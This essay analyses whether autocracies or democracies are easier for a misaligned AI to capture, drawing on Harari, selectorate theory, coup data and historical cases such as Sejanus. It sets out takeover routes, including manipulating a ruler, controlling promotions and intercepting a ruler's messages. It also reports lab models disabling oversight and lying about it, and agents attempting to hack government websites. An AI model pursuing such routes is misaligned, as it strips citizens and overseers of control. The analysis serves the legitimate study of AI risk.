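# Authoritarian and democratic governments as targets for capture by misaligned AI

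## What it means for an AI to capture a government

Governments use artificial intelligence to screen benefit claims, watch crowds and draft documents. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry that a future system with goals of its own could use such a role to gain lasting power over the state. In a 2020 conversation published on the website *China Heritage* (Barmé 2020), the historian Yuval Noah Harari told Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, that he thought a dictatorship would be easier for an AI to take over than a democracy. An obvious objection is that dictators distrust whatever they cannot control. Democracies have courts, legislatures, a free press and sometimes a federal division of power, which may slow an AI down or give it more places to start.

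### Misaligned AI, command and blocking

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Published definitions differ mostly over whose intentions count. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) defines an AI as aligned to a party if it pursues what that party intends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows the intentions to be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice matters in a dictatorship, where a surveillance system that helps the ruler find and jail his critics harms them but is not misaligned with him, because it does what he intends.

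An AI system can be misaligned without malice or consciousness. Developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system may learn to pursue the stand-in instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. The second result is more worrying for a government, because a minister's approval is a similar kind of feedback.

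The usual argument for why a misaligned AI would seek power over a state is that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, and a state can supply both. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept this only conditionally. They argue that whether a system seeks power depends on its objective and the constraints around it, and that not every capable AI must do so. The conditional version is enough for a comparison of regimes, which concerns where an AI would succeed more easily if it tried.

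An AI has captured a government when it holds lasting power over what the state does and the humans in office can no longer correct it. Capture is narrower than "loss of control", the more common term, which covers any situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that humans can also lose control without an AI gaining it. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some of that ability, but no AI has gained it, so this is not capture. The paper adds that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, an AI might run welfare payments in a way the welfare ministry can no longer correct, while the cabinet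 can still close the whole programme.

Capture takes two forms, command and blocking. Under command, the AI can make the state act, for example by spending money, appointing people or moving troops. Blocking is the lesser form, in which the AI can only stop the state from acting, for instance against the AI itself. That might be enough for an AI that only needs to be left alone while it pursues its goal elsewhere. The distinction matters for comparing constitutions, because one that makes it hard for the state to act may also make blocking easy.

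### Four degrees of power over a state

Influence is at the low end. Officials consult an AI and its answers change some of their decisions, but they can still check or ignore them. Dependence begins when an office can no longer do its work without the system. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari compares this to using Google Maps. After a couple of years of following its directions, he says, you no longer know your own city, and although in theory you still decide where to go, in practice the authority has shifted. A dependent ministry is in a bad position but may still be able to recover because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, people who delegate decisions may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

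Capture goes beyond dependence when ministers still sign and parliaments still vote, but an AI determines the outcome. Harari gave the example of a prime minister whose algorithm warns her that a huge financial crisis is about to happen and that the government must take a certain step. It cannot explain why, because no human brain could analyse the data behind the warning. Harari told Tang that the prime minister is still "the official, the one in charge", but "it's the algorithm running the show".

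Suppose an AI system warns a leader of a crisis and recommends a step to prevent it. If she refuses and the crisis comes, she has ignored the only warning anyone had. If she complies and nothing happens, she cannot tell whether the step averted the crisis or the warning was false. A misaligned system could therefore use false warnings to obtain steps that serve some other purpose.

Still, Harari's example falls a little short of capture. After one opaque warning, the politician can still refuse, ask a rival system or get rid of the algorithm. Politicians have always acted on expert advice they could not follow themselves, but in this case no other expert can follow it either. Capture comes later, if at all, when refusing is no longer practical. Harari said that this "is increasingly happening", without naming a case. He gave a later version in May 2024 at the BIS Innovation Summit, an event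 for central bankers. The Sociable reported that he guessed maybe one percent of people really understand the financial system, and asked what happens if that number falls to zero and no president, prime minister or central banker understands it.

The algorithm in the story need not be misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. The prime minister's case is passive. The experiments mostly concern active loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues deliberately excluded the passive kind from their review. The most vivid example of capture and the best laboratory evidence therefore concern different mechanisms. In a real case, the two would probably combine. Officials would come to depend on a system for ordinary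 reasons, and a misaligned system could then exploit that dependence.

Open rule, where the AI governs and everybody knows it, is the far end of the scale. This version is familiar from films, but it seems the least useful to the AI, which would give up secrecy for little extra power.

Militaries sometimes control governments from behind elected leaders. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014), a catalogue of autocracies since 1946, calls this indirect military rule and counts countries ruled this way as autocracies. Competitive elections choose their formal leaders, but the military either keeps popular parties out or controls key policy choices. By the same reasoning, a democracy whose ministers carried out an AI's decisions would no longer be a democracy, so the labels "democratic" and "authoritarian" can only describe a target as it was before the capture.

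*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control by how much damage it does and how hard it is to contain. Its scale runs from deviation (some harm, fairly easy to contain) through bounded loss of control (great damage, difficult but possible to contain) to strict loss of control (maximally severe and permanent). This scale doesn't measure how far an AI has captured a government, because an AI could control a cabinet behind the scenes for years and do little visible harm.

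### Coups, lobbying and break-ins

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by humans using AI that obeys them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that such a coup can also lead to capture by the AI, because plotters might rely on an AI that only appears to obey and later takes power itself. If the new ruler can still retrain the AI or switch it off after the coup, a human, rather than the AI, has captured the government.

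Capture also has an older meaning in economics, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes corporations that lobby hard and push to transform democratic institutions for the sake of efficiency. An AI company that persuades a government to adopt weak rules has done something similar. The beneficiaries are identifiable people with assets and legal liability, and a later government can act against them. Such lobbying is not itself capture by an AI, though it may well contribute indirectly if it puts more AI into public offices with fewer people watching it.

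Breaking into government computers falls far short of capturing a government. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on the danger of leaving AI research to AI agents, misaligned agents have already attempted to hack government websites. This behaviour is serious, but an intruder in a web server makes no decisions about taxes or troops, and officials who find it can disconnect the machine. A break-in could at most be a point of entry, meaning a person, office, system or procedure through which an AI could begin to gain influence over a state.

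### Democracies, autocracies and state capacity

An autocracy, also called a dictatorship or an authoritarian regime, is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections; in a democracy, they can. Geddes and colleagues give fairly concrete rules for telling the two apart. They count an executive as democratic after it wins a direct, reasonably fair and competitive election in which at least 10 percent of the total population could vote, a threshold set low to accommodate older electorates. An indirectly elected executive also qualifies if voters chose at least 60 percent of the electing body in such elections, as does a constitutional successor to an elected leader. A government that wins fairly and then restricts the competition, for example by arresting opposition politicians, becomes autocratic on the day it does so.

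Autocracies differ in who controls policy, appointments and the security services. In a party-based regime, a ruling party controls them and can at times constrain the leader. In a military regime, the officer corps controls them, and the ruling general has to reckon with other generals. In a personalist regime, a single ruler controls appointments and policy. Geddes and colleagues class a general as personalist if his fellow officers cannot restrain him, which they judge by such things as who controls the security apparatus and whether he has had other officers killed or jailed. They also have categories for monarchies and hybrids. Personalist regimes grew steadily as a share of all autocracies between 1946 and 2010, and by the end they rivalled party-based regimes as the most common kind. Dictatorships are therefore several different targets for capture, and an argument about one man and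 his advisers may not apply to a party with a working central committee.

Regime type, which concerns how rulers gain and lose office, is separate from state capacity, which is the state's ability to carry out their decisions, collect taxes and keep order outside the capital. Democracies and autocracies can both have high or low capacity. Geddes and colleagues at least separate the extreme case by giving countries without a central government their own code, so that anarchy does not count as autocracy by default.

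Confusing regime type with state capacity would spoil the comparison between authoritarian and democratic governments. An AI that controls a ministry whose orders nobody follows has gained very little. Wealth, which tends to go with capacity, also affects how much AI a country uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that over half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, and in Singapore use AI tools, compared with under ten percent in many lower-income economies. Most of the high-adoption countries are in Europe and North America. These estimates cover whole populations and come largely from Microsoft Windows data, and use in ministries may differ. But comparing a rich, digitised dictatorship with a poor democracy that runs on paper would mostly measure the effects of wealth.

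### What "easier to capture" means

The phrase hides four questions, and a regime can do well on one and badly on another.

How hard is it to gain entry? This depends on how many points of entry exist and on how carefully people guard them.

How much power an AI gains by entering a government depends partly on three features of its deployment named in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: how critical the surrounding system is, what the AI can reach from it, and what it has permission to do. A chatbot on a tax office's website and a program that approves payments are both inside the tax office, but only the program can move money. The authority of the people the AI works with also matters. An AI advising someone whose orders nobody may refuse could have more influence than one advising an official who needs three other signatures.

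An AI that captures a government may not reveal that it has done so. In laboratory tests described in the same report, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it at all costs. Models then disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when confronted. If an AI hides its capture of a government, how soon anyone notices would depend on people who have both the means to look and the freedom to report what they find.

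*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible" as the critical distinction for planning a response, and the distinction applies to states as well. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible; one has to explain why the ways of recovering would remain blocked. Because the definition of capture includes the word "lasting", a claim that an AI has captured a government needs the same kind of explanation.

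The answers to these questions depend on each other, so estimating odds for each one separately and multiplying them would be misleading. A capture that goes unnoticed for two years is harder to undo than one an auditor finds in a week. If many offices rely on the same AI model, it could get in more easily and go undetected for longer.

### Evidence from neighbouring subjects

No AI is known to have captured a government. Everything that bears on the comparison is therefore indirect, and it comes from four places.

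Political science has the most relevant data. Geddes and colleagues record when each of 280 autocratic regimes began and ended, and how it fell. But their records stop in 2010, and every contender for power they cover was human.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 to show that an established system can lose control quickly and in a way that is hard to reverse. The military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The paper acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but suggests that a future AI might coordinate something similar remotely. The difference is quite large, because the Chilean plotters were officers with troops under their command, while an AI would first have to find people or machines to act for it.

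Experiments test AI systems directly, but under artificial conditions. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They used the phrase to describe the quality of the evidence, not to estimate a probability. None of the studies scored high on external validity, the likelihood that a laboratory result holds in real use. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues describe as a generation behind the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, found no immediate risk of loss of control from the systems of the time, partly because agents reliably failed at longer tasks. Such findings go out of date quickly, and the attempts on government websites are a reason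 not to assume this one still holds.

Records of how governments already use AI are the closest evidence on the offices a misaligned AI might capture. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, using investigative reporting, technical audits and official statements. Many of the systems are covert, and public information about them is incomplete, as the study notes. The study also focuses on how AI helps governments control people, so it can show where states already use AI and how well anyone oversees it, but not how a misaligned system would behave in the same position.

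## The argument that a dictatorship is the easier target

Harari has told two stories about how an AI could take over a dictatorship. In 2020 he told Tang that if he ever wrote a science fiction novel about algorithms taking over, he would set it in the Chinese Communist Party. The party lets an algorithm choose its lower-ranking officials, but not the members of the Politburo, a committee near the top, because those appointments are too political. The algorithm follows all 80 million party members (his figure), collects data about them and learns from experience. Soon nobody understands why it promotes one person over another, but they trust it. One day the Politburo realises that it has lost control. By then, Harari says in the transcript that Barmé published, it is too late, because the algorithm has already picked everyone below.

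In *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, and in an essay for *Wired*, Harari imagines an AI that wins over a single paranoid ruler. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels for the magazine *Noema*, he says that when one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the empire. Harari thinks such people are fairly easy to manipulate, since sultans and Chinese emperors always had concubines, eunuchs and counsellors who knew how to do it. He says that for an AI, manipulating "a paranoid Putin or a paranoid Maduro" would be "like stealing candy from a baby". In *Nexus*, he calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". SuperSummary's study guide to the book quotes this line and notes that Harari means it as a warning, not a prediction.

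Both stories rest on the same argument. In a dictatorship, a few people hold authority and the rest of the state follows their orders, so an AI can gain control of the state by winning over those few. To get the same power in a democracy, the AI would have to persuade millions.

Harari gave Tang a further reason to worry about the few people at the top of an authoritarian regime. He said they are "already primed to accept this kind of logic", because they believe that somebody at the centre should collect all the information and will know best. *AI futures* (Martin, 2026), a mostly sympathetic essay on the book, stresses Harari's point that societies with many independent centres are better at correcting mistakes, so they have a better chance of dealing with an AI that misbehaves.

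An AI that has won over only the ruler loses its influence if he stops trusting it, but an algorithm that has chosen the people in a party's lower ranks might keep its power even after the leaders turn against it. The second outcome is much closer to capture.

Stalin once did something like what the algorithm does in the party story. He became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, when the post looked mostly administrative, and used it to put loyal officials into the provincial organisations that chose delegates to party congresses. In January 1923 Lenin dictated a note proposing that the party remove him from the post. The party kept him, and within a few years his appointees were outvoting his rivals. But those appointees knew that Stalin had promoted them and could promote them again. Officials picked by an opaque algorithm may not feel that they owe it anything, and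 Harari did not tell Tang why they would side with it against the Politburo. Perhaps the algorithm would have learned to favour people who follow its recommendations. Or perhaps nobody would remember how to run appointments without it, and the party would depend on it even if no official felt loyal to it.

*Nexus*, Barcelona City Council's review of the book, objects that Harari gives AI an agency and intent it does not have, since AI is a tool and depends on goals that humans set. This objection is stronger against the story of the manipulated ruler, in which the AI seems to have a plan, than against the party story, which does not require one. An algorithm that promotes whoever scores best on some measure of loyalty could fill a party with people who are good at scoring well on it. AI systems can also pursue goals that humans did not set, as when the agent in the coin experiment ran to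 the coin's old spot although nobody had told it to.

### Could flattery win over a ruler?

The idea that an AI could win over a ruler has some experimental support, much of it from work on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) compared the responses of 11 models with those of humans. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to a model about a real conflict in their lives. Participants who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more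 and were more willing to use it again.

Flattery also affects political opinions. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye, Globig et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them made participants more extreme in their views and more certain of them. They tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the one that challenged them as biased. That last result is probably the most worrying for a ruler, because the AI that told him he was wrong would be the one he suspected of having an agenda.

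*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants tried to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of three numbers while an AI model supplied further examples. A model with no instruction to flatter left people more confident and less likely to find the rule, much as a deliberately sycophantic one did. People who saw an unbiased sample of examples found the rule about five times as often. Even true examples can mislead people in this way if they fit what those people already believe, so an intelligence briefing could mislead a president even if every item in it were true.

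None of this shows that an AI could get a ruler to do something he did not already want to do. Flattery mostly made people surer of what they already thought. An AI seeking control would have to build trust through flattery and then use it to change the ruler's mind, and the experiments did not test whether it could do the latter. They were also short and low-stakes, and the participants had no staff whose job was to contradict the AI.

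A guarded head of state is also harder for an AI to reach than someone with a laptop. Putin, whom Harari names, said in 2018 that he did not own a smartphone. An AI would have to influence him through the people who prepare his briefings, so its target would be several people rather than one paranoid man. Some democratic leaders are easier to reach. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he quite often used AI tools, including ChatGPT, for a second opinion.

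The experiments are evidence about people in general, but they provide very little evidence about differences between regimes. A president is presumably as open to flattery as a dictator, so any difference has to come from who else is talking to them. Kristersson's remark drew criticism in the Swedish press within days. A dictator's aides, by contrast, have good reasons to agree with him, and also with the AI if he likes what it tells him. This supports Harari's argument, though it depends on the aides rather than the ruler's psychology.

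Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review of *Nexus*, argues that people's beliefs are less malleable than Harari supposes. QAnon, a conspiracy theory that he discusses, caught on among Americans who were already inclined to believe such things, so it is poor evidence that AI-made ideologies would win over nearly everyone. This is a fair objection to the line about candy and babies, but it weakens the comparison between regimes less. An AI that needs to persuade only one man can study him for years and keep trying, and it doesn't matter whether the same approach would work on anyone else.

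### Tiberius and Sejanus

Harari points out that no democratic revolution toppled a Roman emperor, while powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens. Of these subordinates, Sejanus most resembles the AI adviser Harari imagines. He commanded the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's own troops, under Tiberius, who ruled from 14 to 37 CE.

Sejanus gathered the guard, until then scattered around the city, into a single camp. According to the historian Tacitus, he also encouraged Tiberius to live away from Rome, expecting to decide who saw the emperor and to control most of the letters, since soldiers carried them. Tiberius left in 26 and settled on Capri. On the way, rocks fell on the party as it dined in a cave, and Sejanus shielded the emperor with his own body. After that, Tacitus writes, Tiberius listened to him even when his advice was disastrous. By 31 Sejanus was consul alongside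 the emperor, and senators courted him as if he were the ruler.

Sejanus fell in a day. Josephus says that Antonia, the widow of Tiberius's brother, sent a trusted slave to Capri to warn Tiberius about him. Tiberius secretly gave Sejanus's command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent Macro to Rome with a letter for the Senate. In Cassius Dio's account, Macro told Sejanus that the letter would grant him new powers, then sent the guardsmen back to their camp and left the city's night watch around the building where the Senate was meeting. The long, rambling letter ended with an order to detain Sejanus. The Senate met again later that day and condemned him to death, and he was dead by nightfall. Some of this may be embellished. Tacitus's account of those months is mostly lost, Dio wrote almost two centuries later, and historians still argue about whether Sejanus was plotting anything.

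The case supports Harari on how easily an adviser can gain power over an autocrat, but it counts against him on how long that power lasts. Sejanus gained more influence than any senator by controlling what the elderly Tiberius heard on his island. But people obeyed Sejanus only because they obeyed Tiberius, and they stopped when Tiberius turned against him in a letter. The concentration of authority that had made Sejanus powerful also let Tiberius destroy him in a day, and senators who had courted him that morning voted for his death. Sejanus never had the kind of command that capture requires, because Tiberius could still correct the mistake of trusting him.

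Tiberius only narrowly succeeded, though. He needed a letter that Sejanus's soldiers had not carried, a replacement he could trust and armed men from outside the guard. He was far from sure the plan would work, and the biographer Suetonius says he kept ships ready in case he had to flee. An AI that sorted a ruler's messages, drafted his replies and passed his orders to the security services could interfere at each of these points. It could withhold Antonia's letter, or falsely claim in a summary attached to it that she was unwell.

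Macro took over Sejanus's position, and Tacitus reports that in AD 37 he had the dying Tiberius smothered. Tiberius had removed Sejanus but kept the arrangement that made him dangerous. A dictator who discovers that his AI has deceived him may well replace it with another model in the same role.

### Algorithms and the careers of Chinese officials

The Chinese Communist Party has long judged local officials partly by numbers, setting them targets for things like economic growth and public order, so an algorithm like the one in Harari's story would fit into the existing system. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, studied promotions at several levels of the Chinese state and found that economic performance counted for more at the lower levels than at the higher ones. This is roughly the division in Harari's plot, where the leaders give the algorithm control of local appointments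 and keep the political ones for themselves.

The Chinese Communist Party already uses some software to monitor its members and officials. Since 2019 party members have used an app, Xuexi Qiangguo, that awards points for studying Xi Jinping's ideas, and some workplaces have ranked their staff by score. The *South China Morning Post* described an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust in 2019, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with the party's disciplinary bodies. The system searched more than 150 government databases for signs of misconduct, such as odd transfers of property, and had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. One of the researchers admitted that it was not very good for finding out how a conclusion had been reached.

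An opaque algorithm that monitors officials has therefore been tried. But Zero Trust flagged people for investigation and did not promote anyone, and humans decided what to do about the cases it found. Its trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country's administrative area. Several local governments had already switched it off, apparently in part because officials disliked it, whereas in Harari's scenario the lower ranks are the algorithm's power base.

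The Chinese Communist Party's formal rules leave appointments to people. Under its 2019 regulations on choosing leading officials, a party committee must discuss an appointment at a meeting with at least two-thirds of its members present, and more than half of the full membership must agree. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because a committee can vote on a shortlist without having chosen who is on it, and an algorithm that wrote the personnel files could influence the outcome. Public evidence is far from showing that algorithms do this, but the party keeps its personnel work secret, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think they don't.

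Even so, the documented cases point to a condition that Harari mentioned only briefly, when he told Tang that the only thing missing was enough trust in the algorithm among the people higher up. Party leaders use appointments to reward allies and block rivals, so they would lose a lot by handing those decisions to an algorithm. They might let software score ten thousand county officials, but they would want a very good reason to let it choose a provincial party secretary.

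### Do millions have to agree?

The argument is weakest in its account of democracy, because democratic ministries buy AI the way they buy other software, without a public vote. Harari said that in a democracy "you need to convince millions of people to trust the algorithm", whereas in an authoritarian regime convincing a handful is enough. But in August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US federal government, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for one dollar per agency for a year. Anthropic made a similar offer within days.

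Harari's own example supports the same point. Just before he made the claim about millions, he described the prime minister who follows an algorithm's warning about a financial crisis without understanding it. The example involves one politician and one machine but no voters, and it applies equally in London and Beijing.

The argument compares millions of voters with a handful of leaders. It would be fairer to compare officials with officials, since in both kinds of regime they install the systems and come to rely on them. The gap between the regimes is then smaller. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that human oversight failed under both because the people using the systems did not follow the rules. Centralised systems that executives run, particularly in the security services and the military, often escape formal oversight. Fragmented systems spread responsibility among so many parties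 that nobody clearly answers for them, which helps them become entrenched. A misaligned system could therefore go unchecked in a democracy too.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which deals with advanced AI that companies use internally before releasing it, takes the worry further. It raises the possibility that governments could come to depend on a company's systems for critical strategic operations. Companies might also advise governments through "oracular" internal AI, which could gradually displace democratic institutions as the place where a society makes its decisions. If the paper is right, an AI could gain great influence in a democracy with the approval of a few executives and ministers, not many more people than the handful Harari describes.

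The remaining argument is about what happens after an AI gains access. A government that buys a chatbot gives an AI a point of entry, and a ministry may eventually come to depend on it. In a democracy, this does not give the AI lasting power, because a new minister can cancel the contract and voters can remove the government that signed it. To keep its position, the AI needs millions of people not to object, or not to find out, though it does not need their trust. That is a lower bar than the one Harari sets, but a dictatorship has no equivalent requirement.

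Harari seems to have moved in this direction. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about *Nexus*, he no longer relies on the millions. He says that an AI that had learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and others. This is a better argument because it holds even if nobody approved of the AI, as long as enough institutions can still refuse to go along with it.

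Harari's account of dictatorship also has a gap, because it assumes that the state will do whatever a captured ruler says. Rulers need supporters, and supporters watch for signs that the ruler has lost control. The generals and governors Harari lists as dangerous subordinates did manipulate emperors, but they also overthrew them, sometimes because someone else was manipulating the emperor. An AI that controlled a dictator would have his enemies as well as his powers. If his orders began to look strange, the people who carried them out would have to decide whether to keep obeying him.

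## The people a government depends on, and what changes when AI replaces them

The officers and officials around a ruler will consider both whether his orders make sense and what would happen to them if he fell. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues built selectorate theory on that second question. The theory partly supports Harari's assumption that whoever controls the ruler controls the state.

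### Why supporters stay loyal

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes a political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope, who had to choose among three candidates. In the Soviet Union it was close to the whole electorate, because almost any citizen had some chance of rising to the top. The winning coalition can be small even when the selectorate is large. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but Saddam needed only the support of the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

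Members of the winning coalition receive private benefits, such as business favours, protection from the law and opportunities to take bribes. If the ruler falls, his successor will need a coalition too, but it may not include the same people.

Suppose S is one million, and the ruler divides $100 million a year in private benefits equally among his winning coalition. Suppose also that a successor would pick his coalition at random from the selectorate and hand out the same sum. A supporter who helps bring down the ruler then has a W/S chance of joining the new coalition.

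| | W = 1,000 | W = 500,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit for each supporter | $100,000 | about $200 |
| Chance of a place under the next ruler | 0.1 percent | about 50 percent |
| Average yearly benefit after defecting | $100 | about $100 |
| Average yearly loss from defecting | $99,900 | about $100 |

The average benefit after defecting is the same in both columns, because (W/S) × ($100 million/W) equals $100 million/S, or $100, regardless of W. But a supporter in the small coalition gives up nearly all of his current benefit by defecting. A rival can promise him more, but nobody can make the rival keep that promise once in power. Members of a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate therefore have strong reasons to stay loyal to their ruler, even if he governs badly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that rulers who impoverish their people tend to stay in office much longer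 than those who make them prosperous.

The example exaggerates, because successors don't pick their coalitions at random. A general who commands the only tank division near the capital has much better odds of being picked than one in a thousand. Clarke and Stone (2008) also dispute the statistical evidence for the theory. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, they argue that the method behind it suffers from omitted variable bias, so it may credit coalition size with effects that have other causes, such as other features of democracy. The reasoning about what supporters stand to lose could still be right, but it's a weaker basis for predictions than the amount of data behind it suggests.

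### Through the ruler or around him

An AI that controlled the ruler might inherit his loyal supporters. They would not have to know about the AI or think the ruler's decisions wise. As long as they kept receiving benefits that a new ruler would end, they would have a reason to carry out orders they found odd. Leonid Brezhnev was seriously ill for much of his last few years as Soviet leader and could do little work. His colleagues kept him in office until he died in 1982, partly because a new leader might have replaced them.

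An AI could also try to turn the ruler's supporters against him. A dictator with 1,000 essential supporters might fall if he lost only the commander of his guard and a few others in the right posts. Recruiting those few looks much easier than winning over half a million people, but the incentives that keep supporters loyal would work against the AI. Each person it approached would have to bet $100,000 a year on its promise, and could earn the ruler's gratitude by reporting the approach. That person would also know less about what an AI wanted than about what a rival general wanted. So on this theory an AI would probably do better by controlling the ruler, as in Harari's account, than by plotting against him.

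Control of the leader is worth less in the democracy with a coalition of 500,001, because supporters who lose about $100 by switching sides have little reason to tolerate strange policies. But the coalition may be smaller than one would expect from the number of voters. In many Indian constituencies, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders had to satisfy a few patrons rather than many voters. On scales with a maximum of 1, India generally scored between 0.90 and 0.95 for democracy but only 0.75 for the size of its coalition. An AI that influenced the patrons could bypass most voters.

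### How dictators lose power

Insiders often overthrow authoritarian rulers, which shows that supporters do not always stay loyal. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of those 303, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

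Svolik's 68 percent figure excludes dictators who died naturally or who left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. Roughly two-thirds of the dictators in his data lost power by nonconstitutional means, so insiders removed somewhat under half of the total.

The data are consistent with selectorate theory, because they show who removes dictators, not how often a given supporter rebels. A general may stay loyal for twenty years and then change his mind in a week. An AI that depended on one ruler would still be at risk, since the people best placed to notice a change in him are also the most likely to remove him. They wouldn't have to prove that an AI had captured him. In Tunisia in 1987, Prime Minister Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had a group of doctors declare the 84-year-old President Habib Bourguiba unfit to rule, and took his place.

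An AI might keep its position after the ruler it served is removed. Geddes and colleagues distinguish three outcomes when a dictator falls. The same leadership group may stay in power under a new leader. The country may democratise, as Tunisia began to do when Ben Ali fled in January 2011 and members of the elite that had backed him cooperated in the change. Or a new autocracy may take over, as the clerics did in Iran in 1979. An AI that had only advised the old ruler could lose its position in any of these cases. But if it ran the payroll and personnel files of a regime that survived, the new leader would need it immediately.

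### One ruler, a party or a junta

Dictatorships differ in how much an AI would gain by controlling the dictator. Svolik separates dictators whose allies can still credibly threaten to remove them from "established autocrats", who have grown too powerful for that. Established autocrats largely correspond to the rulers of personalist regimes, and their inner circles rarely bring them down. Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign occupier, Muammar Qaddafi fell to an uprising, and Stalin died after a stroke. If an AI controlled such a ruler, nobody around him would have the power to correct him. But capture has to last, and the AI's position would depend on one man's life. When he died, the AI would have to win over a successor who might bring his own advisers and resent the old ones.

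In party-based regimes, an AI would gain less from influencing the leader and more from working inside the party organisation. Svolik argues that when a politburo meets regularly under fixed rules, a dictator's allies can see what he is doing and detect early any attempt to take more than his share of power. His argument is about ambitious leaders, but the same meetings could expose a leader whose judgement had suddenly changed. A general secretary under an AI's influence would have to defend its proposals to colleagues who know him well, some of whom want his job. But parties outlive their leaders, so an AI inside the party bureaucracy, as in Harari's story about Chinese promotions, could stay there through several general secretaries.

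In a military junta, both the coalition and the selectorate are small. If the selectorate is 20 officers and the chief needs a coalition of 11, an officer who deserts him has a 55 percent chance of a place in the next coalition, even if the new chief picks at random. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore expect little loyalty in juntas and monarchies. The officers also command their own troops. If an AI controlled the chief, they could overthrow him within weeks of his first strange order.

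Machiavelli wrote in *The Prince* that the Turkish sultan's kingdom would be hard to conquer, because his ministers were his slaves and would not help an invader, but easy to hold afterwards. An invader could get into France with the help of a discontented baron, but the other barons would then make it hard for him to stay. If the comparison carries over, a regime with several independent centres of power may be easier for an AI to enter and harder for it to keep. But an AI, unlike an invading army, could bypass a ruler's loyal ministers by talking to the ruler directly.

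### Rival security services

Many dictators split their armed forces so that no single commander can overthrow them, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. Saddam Hussein kept the regular army away from Baghdad, used the Republican Guard as a counterweight to it, and trusted only the smaller Special Republican Guard inside the city. Several intelligence agencies watched all these forces and one another. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, though creating a new rival force can provoke officers into attempting a coup.

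The same rivalry can stop a security chief who has become too powerful. After Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria controlled the Soviet police and security apparatus, including the men who guarded the Kremlin. His colleagues in the leadership turned to the army, and on 26 June Marshal Georgy Zhukov and other officers arrested him at a meeting in the Kremlin. They waited until dark to smuggle him past his own guards. He was tried and shot in December. An AI that had captured one security service would still face an army it did not control, provided the service and the army did not rely on the same model.

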